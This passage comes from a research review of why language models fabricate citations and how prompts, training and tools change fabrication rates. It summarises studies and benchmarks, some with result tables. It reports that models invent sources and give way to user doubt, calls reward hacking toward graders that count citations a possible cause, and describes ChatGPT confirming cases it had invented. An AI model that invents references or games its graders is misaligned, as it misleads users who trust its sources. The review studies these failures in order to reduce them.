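These findings matter when a user challenges a citation, because the complaint can determine which sources the model looks for next. "That study is too old" pushes the model towards recent papers, which it recalls poorly, while "I've never heard of that study" might push it towards famous ones. Two equally critical complaints could therefore change the fabrication rate in opposite directions.

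### When nobody asks for a source

Neither comparison between kinds of source includes a message with no mention of sources. The five regimes all require citations, so comparing them shows how the demands differ, but not what happens when a message doesn't demand citations.

Naser included a control without a source request. Because its answers contained no recognisable citations, Naser concludes that the request causes the fabrication. But the control's instructions told the model, "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references." The result shows that ten models can follow a ban on citations, but leaves open whether they cite unasked. Naser also used a stricter program to detect citations in these answers, which makes a count of zero more likely. An ordinary user who asks about naps neither requests nor forbids sources, and a model may then mention a study unprompted.

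Leaving out a request for citations might also replace faulty references with unsupported claims. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents under looser or stricter citation rules. Stricter rules were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while prompts without such rules more often led to unsupported claims.

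In the nap conversation, a model that isn't asked for a source might state that naps improve recall by 15%. If the user asks for proof, it might add the invented article. Only the second answer counts toward the fabrication rate, but the 15% figure is equally unfounded in both. Fewer fabricated citations therefore don't necessarily mean more accurate answers.

Davis and Mahmoud's study is small, with an average of nine documents per system split among the different rules. The category "invalid or inconsistent" is broader than "fabricated", since a citation to a real paper with the wrong year could qualify. The study is still useful because its results are in the same direction as those of Naboulsi's experiment, and it includes well-known commercial systems, which Naboulsi's main experiment did not.

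### When the message already contains a citation

Users sometimes cite sources in their prompts, and these may also be made up. For example, someone who doubts the 15% might write, "According to Lindqvist (2019), the improvement is 5%." Two large tests measure how a citation in the prompt affects whether the model gets a fact wrong, but neither records whether the model invents a source.

FalseCite, a test by Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, uses about 82,000 false statements. The researchers presented each one alone, with a false attribution chosen at random, and with one that suited the topic. All three models they tested made more errors when the statement had a source:

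| Model | No source | Random source | Source suited to the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0% | 63.6% | 61.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.6% | 53.3% | 45.8% |
| Falcon 7B | 62.5% | 77.9% | 70.8% |

Of the three models, all now old, GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate without a source and had the largest increase with one. The increase occurred even when the source didn't fit the topic, which suggests the models reacted mainly to the presence of an authority.

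*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) introduces AuthorityBench, a newer test that adds true statements and real citations. The test contains about 110,000 statements from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. The researchers paired true and false statements with real and fabricated citations, in about equal numbers of each combination, and also presented each statement without a citation. A language model with the correct answers then judged the replies of seven models.

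Attaching a fabricated citation to a true statement raised the error rate in all seven models, by 3.2 percentage points (DeepSeek V3.2) to 22.3 points (Llama 3.1 8B). Real citations also raised it in six of the seven. When the statement was false, a fabricated citation lowered the error rate for Llama, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, by as much as 13.9 points, but raised it for Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini and two of Google's Gemma models. DeepSeek showed no clear change.

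The three models that improved on false statements when given a citation also had the three largest increases in error on true ones. Khurana and colleagues suggest that a citation prompts some models to examine the statement more closely. A simpler explanation is that the citation made these three more inclined to reject whatever it supported. That would reduce errors on false statements and increase them on true ones, without making the models better at telling the two apart.

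The models might have treated the fabricated citations as unreliable because half of them came from the wrong field, such as a law journal cited for a medical fact. That can't explain the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose error rate was almost the same whether or not the field matched. The journal's prestige made no consistent difference in any model. The citation's position did affect the error rate, and opening the sentence with "According to" was one of the two formats with the highest error rates in five of the seven models.

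If these reactions carry over to conversations, a user who challenges the nap figure by naming Lindqvist could lead one model to accept 5% and another to reject it, even if 5% is correct. Either model might then cite more studies to support its position. Mao and colleagues report that false sources made models more likely to add invented supporting material, but they did not count the references in that material.

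The error rates in FalseCite don't measure how often models fabricated citations, because the judge, GPT-4.1, had no web access and followed instructions to assess the claim, not the source. For example, Mistral cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Golden State Warriors play only in California. The newspaper had published no such report, but GPT-4.1 accepted the answer because the team plays its home games there.

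## What training and internal signals suggest about the cause

A model that has no study to support the nap figure can say so, but many models invent one instead. There are three main explanations. On the recall account, the model has not retained the reference and fills the gap with plausible details. On the reward account, training gave high scores to answers that looked well supported, whether or not their sources existed. On the instruction-following account, training taught the model to do what users ask, so it produces a source when the user wants one.

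A model may fabricate citations for more than one of these reasons, but each predicts a different pattern. If poor recall is the main cause, fabrication should be rare for famous works and common for obscure ones. If rewards are the cause, fabrication should increase during the training stages that use them, and models should cite sources even when nobody asks. If models are just following instructions, the fabrication rate should depend mainly on how firmly the request demands a source.

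### Famous papers and forgotten ones

Niimi used a paper's citation count as a rough measure of how often its details appear in a model's training text. For GPT-4.1's references that matched a real work, a program scored how closely the generated details resembled the true ones, with 1 meaning nearly identical. The score rose by about 0.2 for each tenfold increase in citations, and its correlation with the logarithm of the citation count was 0.75. On a fitted curve, recall improved fastest at around 90 citations. Nearly word-for-word recall became consistent at about 1,250 citations.

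GPT-4.1 learned the parts of a reference unevenly. Titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as citation counts rose, while co-authors and journal names were mostly wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to the citation count. This uneven recall could explain why false references often contain some true parts.

A nonexistent paper has no citation count, so the correlation covers only the details of real works. Niimi also compared the less-cited and more-cited halves of all 100 references on a scale from 0 (nonexistent) to 2 (entirely correct). The less-cited half averaged 0.73 and the more-cited half 1.25. The 17 nonexistent works presumably all fell in the less-cited half, and without them that half would average about 1.09, much closer to the other. The prompt also required structured data on five papers with no explanation, so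 GPT-4.1 had little room to abstain.

A larger test also supports the recall account. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked nine open models for 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 computer science topics. All nine got a smaller share of titles right when asked for 15 references than when asked for 5. For Mistral Small, the share fell from 52.7% to 34.1%. The first two references in a list were the most accurate, as one would expect if models start with the works they recall best.

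Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show mathematically why a base model makes such errors even if its training text contains none. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no general pattern can predict. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that a new question concerns a fact that never appeared at all. In simplified form, the result is

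error rate ≥ *s* − *δ* − small corrections,

where *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, and *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those in its training text. The corrections shrink as the training text grows and as each question has more possible wrong answers.

The page range of a little-known article is like a birthday in that it can't be inferred from anything else about the article. But the result does not make fabrication inevitable, because a model that abstains whenever it is unsure avoids these errors, though its *δ* is larger.

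### Why guessing can score better than abstaining

Kalai and colleagues also give an example close to a fabricated citation. When asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title and year. Poor recall explains why the titles were wrong, but not why the chatbots gave one instead of saying they didn't know.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a test asks two models for 100 references, and both models know 50 of them. For the other 50, one model abstains, while the other guesses and is right five times:

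| | Abstains when unsure | Guesses when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct references | 50 | 55 |
| Fabricated references | 0 | 45 |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 50 | 55 |
| Score with one point off per error | 50 | 10 |

Without a penalty, the model that invents 45 references wins. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold *t* and that a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

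*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, and with a threshold of 90%, it costs nine.

In one study of ten widely used tests, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who adjust their models to do well on such tests will encourage guessing. This is an argument about incentives, however, and the researchers did not compare models trained with and without credit for "I don't know".

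Naboulsi considers a worse incentive, which can arise in stages of post-training where people or programs judge which of two answers is better. If they like answers with sources but don't look the sources up, a fabricated reference scores as well as a real one, and the model is rewarded for guessing even when it guesses wrong. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a stand-in measure while doing worse at what it was meant to measure.

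### How the rate changed during training

If rewards cause fabrication, it should rise when training begins to use them. To test this, Naboulsi compared models at four points: the base model, the model after training on example answers, the model after training on preferences between answers, and the final release. On questions about obscure but real sources, the estimated answer-level rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final ones. Over all the questions and prompts, the rates were:

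| Model family | Base model | After example answers | After preferences | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 13B | 3.3% | 34.1% | 49.4% | 48.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 9.4% | 35.6% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 9.0% | 28.5% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Training on example answers accounted for 60% to 68% of the total rise in each model family. At that stage the model learns to imitate answers, and nobody scores what it writes. Preference training added another 12 to 16 percentage points, and the last stage changed little. Reward could therefore explain some of the increase, but most of it came before any scoring began. A weaker version of the reward explanation would still hold if the people who selected the example answers also favoured ones with many sources.

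Most of the increase seems to come from models citing more often. Among answers with citations, the share containing a fabricated one was 62% for the OLMo-2 base model and 63% for its final release. For Tülu 3 70B, it was 48% both before and after post-training. Only Tülu 3 8B got clearly worse, going from 44% to 65%, and its answers with citations also had more citations each after post-training. This comparison is rough because the base models may have cited mainly on questions that were easier for them.

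Chen and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison of models before and after post-training, because they required a fixed number of references in a fixed format. A base model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family got 57.1% of titles right when asked for five references and 32.5% when asked for 15. Its post-trained version got 55.2% and 34.4%, so post-training had hardly changed what this model could recall. Other training can damage recall. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model further trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 got 10.9% of titles right in lists of 15, compared with 29.1% for the ordinary assistant version.

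Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on questions about obscure sources, because a citable work exists but the model probably can't recall it. This did not happen. Each training stage multiplied the odds of fabrication by 2.41 on questions about well-known academic sources, and the multiplier for obscure ones was only 1.09 times as large (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21).

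With twelve models, the experiment had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three models raised this chance to 83%, and the estimate fell to 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction from the one predicted. This is fair evidence against the specific prediction but weaker evidence against the reward account as a whole, because a reward for citing anything would encourage fabrication on every kind of question.

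### A grader that counts citations

Naboulsi then tested whether a grader that never checks sources would prefer the models that fabricate more. The grader was a simple program that used only four features of an answer: the number of citations, whether their format was correct, and whether the authors' names and the venues looked plausible. After training on Tülu 3 answers, it compared 3,600 pairs of OLMo-2 answers, each with one answer from the base model and one from the final release. It chose the final release's answer in 85.8% of the pairs.

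The main reason was the number of citations, which averaged 0.09 per answer for the base model and 1.31 for the final release. Among the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations, the preference fell to 51.6%, and Naboulsi concludes that convincing details added almost nothing. But 856 of those pairs were ties, which count as half a win for each side, and the program chose the final release in 38 of the other 48. Those 48 pairs are too few to establish whether convincing details would also influence a grader.

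Half of the program's training material came from base models and half from post-trained models, so it appears to have learned to tell their answers apart rather than to imitate human judges. The experiment shows that a reward for citation count would favour models that fabricate more, but not that any developer used such a reward.

### Why the conclusion is "possibly, but not proven"

Naboulsi considers whether fake citations are a form of reward hacking and concludes "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models fabricate far more when the prompt asks for sources, and a careless grader would prefer their answers. However, fabrications were expected to concentrate on obscure sources and did not. The study also never changed the reward. Naboulsi compared models that developers had already trained, and each stage of training changes many things at once.

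Instruction-following could also explain these results. A post-trained model gives two citations when asked for two, and if it can recall only one, it invents the other. Base models are worse at following requests, so they mostly cite nothing. This explanation fits less well with the rise in fabrication after the request for a longer answer on questions with no real source. But if the questions themselves invited a source, the model was still following instructions.

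A researcher could separate the two accounts by further training two copies of a model that has already learned from example answers. One copy's grader would reward the number of citations, and the other's would reward only citations it had looked up and found. If the first copy then fabricated more citations in response to the same prompts, the reward would be the cause. Both copies would need to follow other kinds of instruction equally well.

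### Can a program detect fabrication inside the model?

If a model has an internal sign that a reference is false and still gives it, then poor recall can't be the whole explanation. Researchers look for such signs with a probe, a simple program that uses the model's internal vectors to score each piece of text.

The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen fabricated citation higher than a randomly chosen real one. An AUROC of 1 means that the probe ranks every fabricated citation above every real one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

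Naboulsi first trained a probe on 4,026 true and false statements about general knowledge and science. It scored 0.947 on other statements of this kind but only 0.434 on citations by Tülu 3 8B. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored between 0.398 and 0.625, so 0.434 is indistinguishable from chance. Probes at other layers scored at most 0.528.

A second probe, trained on citations, scored 0.886 on citations from questions it had not seen, meaning it was right in about 89 of every 100 pairs. Naboulsi checked whether the probe was only detecting hard questions, on which fabrication might be more common. A probe trained to predict difficulty scored only 0.522, although the measure of difficulty had just five levels. Naboulsi had planned to use a 70-billion-parameter model but had the resources to run only the smaller one, in compressed form.

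The second probe's success does not show that the model represents which citations are false. A probe can use anything that tends to accompany fabrication, such as a bland title or a string of common surnames. This probe also read the vectors for the citation's own words, so the signal may not have existed before the model wrote them. Even if the information is present earlier, the model may not use it when choosing what to write. A useful control would be a program that classifies each reference from its text alone. If it did as well as the probe, the probe's success could be explained without assuming that the model holds any further information.

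Results from Chen and colleagues strengthen this doubt. They fed finished references back into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained separate probes to detect wrong titles, authors, years, venues and identifiers. Each probe scored 0.81 to 0.92 on its own part of the reference, but close to chance (0.46 to 0.59) on the others. The model therefore seems to have no general signal for "this reference is false". The probe for wrong years worked best at the second of 64 layers, where the vectors are still close to the words, so it may have learned only that models get certain years wrong more often.

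The team then changed the activity of the neurons (the model's smallest computing units) that the analysis had linked to wrong titles. Quadrupling their activity cut the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 4.7%. But the share of correct author lists also fell, from 17.5% to zero, so the change may have damaged the model's output generally. Switching them off raised the share of correct titles to 82.8%, whereas switching off random neurons lowered it to 59.9%. Each condition involved about 100 references, so the improvement amounts to six or seven titles.

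Asking a model the same question repeatedly can reveal its uncertainty without access to its internals. Rao and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which models asked who wrote a reference gave different names each time if it was fabricated, but recalled the authors if it was real. This suggests that models contain information that could help them abstain, but do not use it.

A model might also fabricate a citation because it recognises a name, such as a sleep researcher's, even though it can't recall any of that person's papers. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal signals that mark whether a model recognises something as an entity it can recall facts about. They studied general facts, not citations.

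### Neurons linked to both false answers and giving way

One study links false answers, though not fabricated citations specifically, to a user's doubts. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for neurons whose activity distinguished wrong trivia answers from right ones in six open models. Fewer than one in a thousand neurons were enough to tell them apart. The same neurons also helped to detect made-up answers about nonexistent things, such as an invented medicine. A program that read these neurons was 72% to 97% accurate for five models, but only 43% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing.

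When the team then amplified these neurons by up to three times, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise, rely on misleading text and agree with a user who wrongly rejected a correct answer. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to put satisfying a request ahead of the truth. If so, models may invent sources and give way to criticism partly for the same reason.

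The neurons also predicted wrong answers in the base models, and post-training had changed them less than most other neurons. This suggests that the tendency to make things up exists before developers apply any rewards. The low fabrication rates of Naboulsi's base models are compatible with this, since those models rarely cited anything.

However, the researchers amplified the neurons artificially and did not measure whether a user's criticism makes them more active. An experimenter could test this by recording the neurons' activity while a model writes a citation, once after criticism and once after a neutral message of the same length.

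### What each account predicts after a challenge

Criticism gives a model no new knowledge of the literature. If poor recall is the main cause of fabrication, the message "I think you made that figure up" should not change the reliability of each reference much. The citation-level fabrication rate should rise only when the complaint steers the model away from the works it recalls best. This would happen if a user rejected the first two studies and asked for another, because Chen and colleagues found that the first two references in a list were the most accurate.

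If models fabricate citations because they follow instructions, the user's tone should matter little. In the nap conversation, polite and angry requests for two studies should produce about the same number of false references, and criticism without a request for sources should produce few. A demand for four studies should produce more false references than a demand for two, whether or not the user has criticised anything.

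Under the reward account, criticism could have an effect even without a request for sources. A user who doubts an answer is indicating that it did not look well supported, so a model that has learned to look well supported might respond by adding references. If so, in the four-message experiment on naps, the group that received criticism but no source request would have a higher answer-level rate than the group that received only thanks.

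But if graders in training preferred an apology and a retraction when users objected, the model should withdraw the 15% figure and cite less. We therefore can't use the reward account to predict whether the model will cite more or less without knowing which replies graders preferred in such conversations, and neither Kalai and colleagues nor Naboulsi studied that.

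## How far instructions in the prompt reduce fabrication

If a model invents sources because the user seems to want them, telling the model that having no source is acceptable may help. A developer can easily add this to the system prompt. Other measures take more work, such as changing which parts of the conversation the model reads, or connecting it to the web or a bibliographic database.

No known study has tested any of these measures by counting fabricated citations after a user challenges the model. Most studies used a single request. Of the three described here that used multi-turn conversations, only HalluHard checked references, and its simulated users never criticised an answer.

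### Permission to admit uncertainty

One of Naboulsi's four prompts added a single sentence to the bare question. It told the model to say so plainly if it was not certain that a source existed, because "uncertainty is preferred over a wrong citation". Across the twelve models, the share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%. The share with a fabricated citation fell too. The table divides the same 900 questions first by subject and then by whether a source existed:

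| Questions | Question only | With permission | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 38.7% | 11.3% | 71% |
| Medical | 43.5% | 14.5% | 67% |
| Legal | 17.9% | 7.7% | 57% |
| Well-known source exists | 16.2% | 11.4% | 29% |
| Obscure source exists | 29.4% | 8.2% | 72% |
| No source exists | 55.0% | 13.9% | 75% |

Permission reduced fabrication most when the model was least likely to know a source. For the nine post-trained models alone, the published coefficients imply that it cut the odds of fabrication by 32% when a well-known source existed, 88% when only an obscure one did, and 91% when there was none.

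Real citations disappeared as well. Naboulsi does not report how many, but the published rates allow a rough estimate. With the question alone, about 33.5% of answers contained a fabrication, and another 34% cited something without one. With permission, these shares fell to about 11% and 21%. For every 100 questions, the extra sentence therefore removed about 22 answers with a fabricated citation and about 14 without one. (A few of those 14 will have had only unverifiable citations.)

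Among answers that still cited something, the share containing a fabrication fell from about half to about 35%, even though these answers had slightly more citations each (1.44 instead of 1.29). The models therefore did not drop references at random, which would have left the share at about half. A user who receives a reference from a model with this instruction still can't assume it is real.

A model can also leave out a reference without admitting that it has none. Naboulsi's paper is unclear about which the models did. One passage gives an abstention rate of 41%, roughly the share of all answers without a citation, while another calls abstention "near zero". If "near zero" refers to open admissions, most models just left out the source. In the nap conversation, the user would still read that recall improves by 15%, without a warning that the model has no study to cite.

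The effect of permission varied greatly between models. In Naboulsi's fuller statistical analysis, a difference of one standard deviation between models changed permission's effect on the odds by a factor of about 3.4, compared with 1.2 for the request for a longer answer. All twelve were open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Naboulsi contrasts them with newer, leading models in a study by Ren and colleagues, which covered science problems rather than citations. In that study, instructions against shortcuts raised the abstention rate from 0% to 27.3%.

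Naboulsi added the permission only to the bare question, never to the request for two citations. A user who writes "I think you made that figure up. Which studies show this?" is demanding evidence, which could make the permission less effective. The four-message experiment proposed earlier has the same gap, because its final question always lets the model say that it knows of no studies. This permission could hide an effect of criticism, so an experimenter should also run a version without it.

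### Demanding accuracy or asking for fewer references

Many users include an instruction such as "only cite real papers". Unlike permission to abstain, this gives the model no alternative if it can't recall one. The experiments discussed here do not isolate its effect. Zhao, Tang and Qian cite earlier work in which false references remained common despite explicit instructions to ground them in sources. Strict rules may even increase fabrication, as in Davis and Mahmoud's small study, where they were associated with more invalid references. Naser's instruction forbidding citations removed them all, but it would remove real ones too.

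Asking for fewer references lowers the answer-level fabrication rate, but it is less clear whether each reference also becomes more reliable. Chen and colleagues found that all nine of their models got a larger share of titles right in lists of 5 than in lists of 15. *GhostCite* (2026), however, found no consistent relation between the number of citations requested (10, 20 or 30) and the fabrication rate across 13 models. The two results are compatible if models use up the works they recall best within the first few references. In that case, cutting a list from 30 to 10 would help much less than cutting it from 10 to 3.

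### Reasoning before answering

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on snowballing, asking models to work step by step greatly reduced errors. Many current models have this built in, with a setting for how much they reason before replying. Fan and colleagues varied the setting on HalluHard's legal questions, without web search:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Failed claims | Claims checked | Different references |
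|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 1,267 | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 1,449 | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 1,477 | 920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 1,184 | 734 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,454 | 1,073 |

Some reasoning helped GPT-5.2 a great deal, but more reasoning did not reliably help further. For Claude Opus 4.5, raising the effort lowered the failure rate only slightly, while the number of different references grew by 46%. About 651 of its checked claims failed at high effort, up from about 547 at low effort.

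The failure rate counts both wrong references and unsupported content, so the table can't show how much of GPT-5.2's improvement came from fewer fabricated citations. Reasoning made no meaningful difference to DeepSeek's model, whose average failure rate across the four subjects was 75.8% without it and 76.8% with it.

Reasoning might help by making gaps in a model's knowledge easier to detect. In Fan and colleagues' separate test with short questions, GPT-5.2 declined to answer more often when it reasoned, especially about little-known works. DeepSeek's model showed the opposite trend. A developer would have to test reasoning on the particular model, and using it makes answers slower and often longer.

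### Asking the model to check its own references

An early form of self-checking relied on models giving inconsistent answers about who wrote an invented reference. Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this test on GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) reports that these checks reduced the false discovery rate, meaning the share of false references among those the check accepts, by 20% to 30%. The method needs no database, but it requires several extra questions for each reference, and many false ones still pass.

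A self-check can also reject real references. Kim and colleagues found that models without a database wrongly flagged between 5% and 70% of real references. Suppose a model gives 100 references, 40 of them false, and its self-check catches 32 of the false ones. If it also flags 5% of the real references, the user loses 3 of the 60 real ones, and 8 of the remaining 65 references are false (12%). If it flags 70%, the user loses 42 real ones, and 8 of the remaining 26 are false (31%).

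Dedicated reference checkers have this trade-off too. *CiteAudit* (2026) reports that existing commercial and open-source tools often had trouble catching false references without also rejecting genuine ones. Kim and colleagues note that ICLR, a machine-learning conference, ran an automated reference checker on its 2026 submissions and reported a significant rate of false alarms.

A user's request to check an answer is a mild challenge, and the model may respond to the implied doubt instead of the facts. In Hu and Qu's experiment, a plain request to double-check turned 10.3% of correct answers into wrong ones. In *Mata*, ChatGPT made the opposite error and confirmed cases it had invented. Checking in a new conversation avoids some of this pressure. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims when Zhang and colleagues asked about them separately, although those claims were not citations.

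### Reminders during a long conversation

An instruction at the start of a conversation may have less effect after many turns, so a developer might repeat it. Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared three policies over 12-turn conversations in *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, a pilot study presented at ICML 2026. The chatbot received periodic grounding prompts, a single opening instruction that gave it a safety-minded persona, or no intervention. Nine simulated users each had one conversation under each policy, 27 in total. Two OpenAI models scored how far the chatbot had endorsed unsupported beliefs, from −1 to 4.

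Periodic prompts lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers considered all 512 ways of swapping the two conditions within the nine pairs. The reported *p*-value of 0.0078 means that only four of these gave a difference at least as large.

The repeated prompts did not detectably outperform the single opening instruction. The difference was 0.03 points, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.18, so any advantage of repetition was probably small on this scale. The scoring models were not given the instructions, but a program could identify the policy from the chatbot's replies in 55.6% of cases, against 33.3% by guessing, so the scoring models might have identified it too.

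The result comes from only nine simulated users, so it may not carry over to real ones. It also concerns whether a chatbot agrees with beliefs, which it can do without citing anything. A comparable test on citations would tell the chatbot at the start of every conversation that it may abstain, and in some conversations repeat this after each challenge.

### Removing the model's earlier answers

Developers can also remove text from the conversation. Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for a model's tendency to rely too heavily on its earlier replies, which carries errors, invented details and habits of style into later ones. In one example, a user asked for code to group data by one method and then by another. The model reused a setting from the first program, which made the second one faulty. When the team hid the earlier reply, the model wrote correct code.

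The team compared replies based on the full conversation with replies based on shortened versions, using real conversations and four models, including GPT-5.2. Another model, GPT-5, judged which reply was better and which stayed closer to the topic. The results for each shortened version were:

| What the model read | Result compared with the full conversation |
|---|---|
| One-sentence summaries of its earlier replies | Often better |
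| Only the last exchange and the new message | Often about as good |
| User messages only | Slightly lower quality, similar on topic |
| Only the new message | Much worse |

Summaries or the last exchange alone often matched the full conversation while using about an eighth of the text. Summaries also made the typical reply about 25% shorter.

Huang and colleagues measured answer quality, not fabricated citations. A shorter reply has less room for references, so the share of replies with a fabricated reference might fall, but a judge that compares two replies without looking up their sources could still prefer the one with a convincing false reference. In HalluHard, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared in later turns, depending on the model. If those counts are complete, hiding earlier answers could prevent these repeats but would not stop most new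 errors, unless earlier answers also make the model more likely to invent different references.

Removing the earlier answer is a particular problem when the user challenges it, because the challenge refers to that answer. One WildChat user wrote that "the second one is not working", which makes no sense without the list of references. In the nap conversation, the prompt would include "That figure sounds made up" but not the figure.

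A summary of the earlier conversation could avoid repeating a fabricated source by keeping only the disputed claim, for example, "The assistant said that naps improve recall by 15%." A summary that says "The assistant cited a 2017 study showing a 15% improvement" would preserve the fabrication and perhaps make it look more settled. An experimenter could give a model one of these summaries or the full answer, then make the same request for sources in each case and compare the results.

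Users can get a similar effect by opening a new chat. Huang and colleagues classed 36.4% of messages in ongoing conversations as understandable on their own, so this would often take little extra effort. For other messages, the user has to restate whatever the model needs to know.

### Letting the model search the web

A model with web search can look up a paper instead of recalling it. Fan and colleagues compared two models with and without search on all of HalluHard's subjects. The last two rows separate the two ways in which a claim about a research question can fail:

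| Failure rate | GPT-5.2, reasoning | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four subjects | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Research: wrong reference | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
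| Research: unsupported content | 73.8% | 51.6% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Search cut reference failures on research questions by about four fifths in both models. Claude Opus 4.5 still had an overall failure rate of about 30%, but most of its failed research claims cited real sources that did not support them, so this is not a fabrication rate. With search, GPT-5.2 had nearly the same rate of wrong references but far more unsupported claims. Fan and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, often available only as PDF files that the models could not open, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources.

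Search did not help on every subject. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions and Claude did slightly worse on programming questions. Naboulsi cites an earlier study that found commercial legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they search databases of real cases.

Models with search can also invent web addresses. Rao and colleagues tested ten search-equipped systems, mostly from 2025. The share of addresses that were dead and had no archived copy ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, which runs many searches to write a long report. That mode gave about 113 addresses per question, so a typical report contained about 15 that had probably never existed. OpenAI's deep research system gave 41, of which one or two were probably invented. The difference suggests that how a system uses its search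 results matters more than whether it can search.

For four of the OpenAI models with ordinary search, none of the dead addresses had an archived copy. If these models had copied addresses from search results, some of the dead addresses would probably have been real pages that had since gone offline. Rao and colleagues infer from this that the models generated the addresses. But each model supplied only about 300 to 400 addresses.

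The team then gave three newer models a program that tests web addresses, and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These final figures may be too low, because the same results list 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final addresses and 0.5% of Gemini's as probably invented, and invented addresses should be a subset of the dead ones.

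Another 10% to 20% of addresses gave unclear responses. When the team opened 600 of them in a real browser, 89% worked or just blocked automated visitors. If most of the remaining 11% were dead, the final rates would rise by one or two percentage points. The improvement is still large for GPT-5.1, but a working link doesn't show that the page supports the claim.

Learning to use search may also make models less reliable without it. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared older and newer versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen on research-level mathematics, without internet access. The newer versions cited far more, and the number of fabricated references per answer rose in all four pairs of models, several-fold in three of them. One conjecture is that training rewarded these models for citing what they found through search, and that they kept citing when they could no longer look anything up. This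 suggests that a developer who turns off web search should measure fabrication again instead of relying on results obtained with search on.

### Copying references from a database

The strictest measure limits the model to choosing a work and lets a database supply the reference. Szeider built such a system for DBLP, a catalogue of computer science publications. The model searches the catalogue and selects an entry by its identifier. A separate program writes the record to a file, so the model can't change an author or page number.

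Szeider tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 104 vague descriptions of real papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and repeated the test three times. The average results were:

| Result | Web search only | Database, model writes reference | Database, program copies reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
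| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Missing details or authors | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| False details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

With web search alone, the model sometimes changed an unfamiliar name to a more common one or made up page numbers. Access to the database removed these errors even when the model wrote the reference itself. Direct copying mainly fixed missing details. Neither version did much to reduce citations of the wrong paper, because a vague description can fit several works. These citations aren't fabricated, since the papers exist, but they can still mislead the reader.

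The test favours the database somewhat, because every paper was in DBLP and Szeider used DBLP's own records as the correct answers. The model also had to find a particular paper, which is easier than deciding whether any paper supports a claim.

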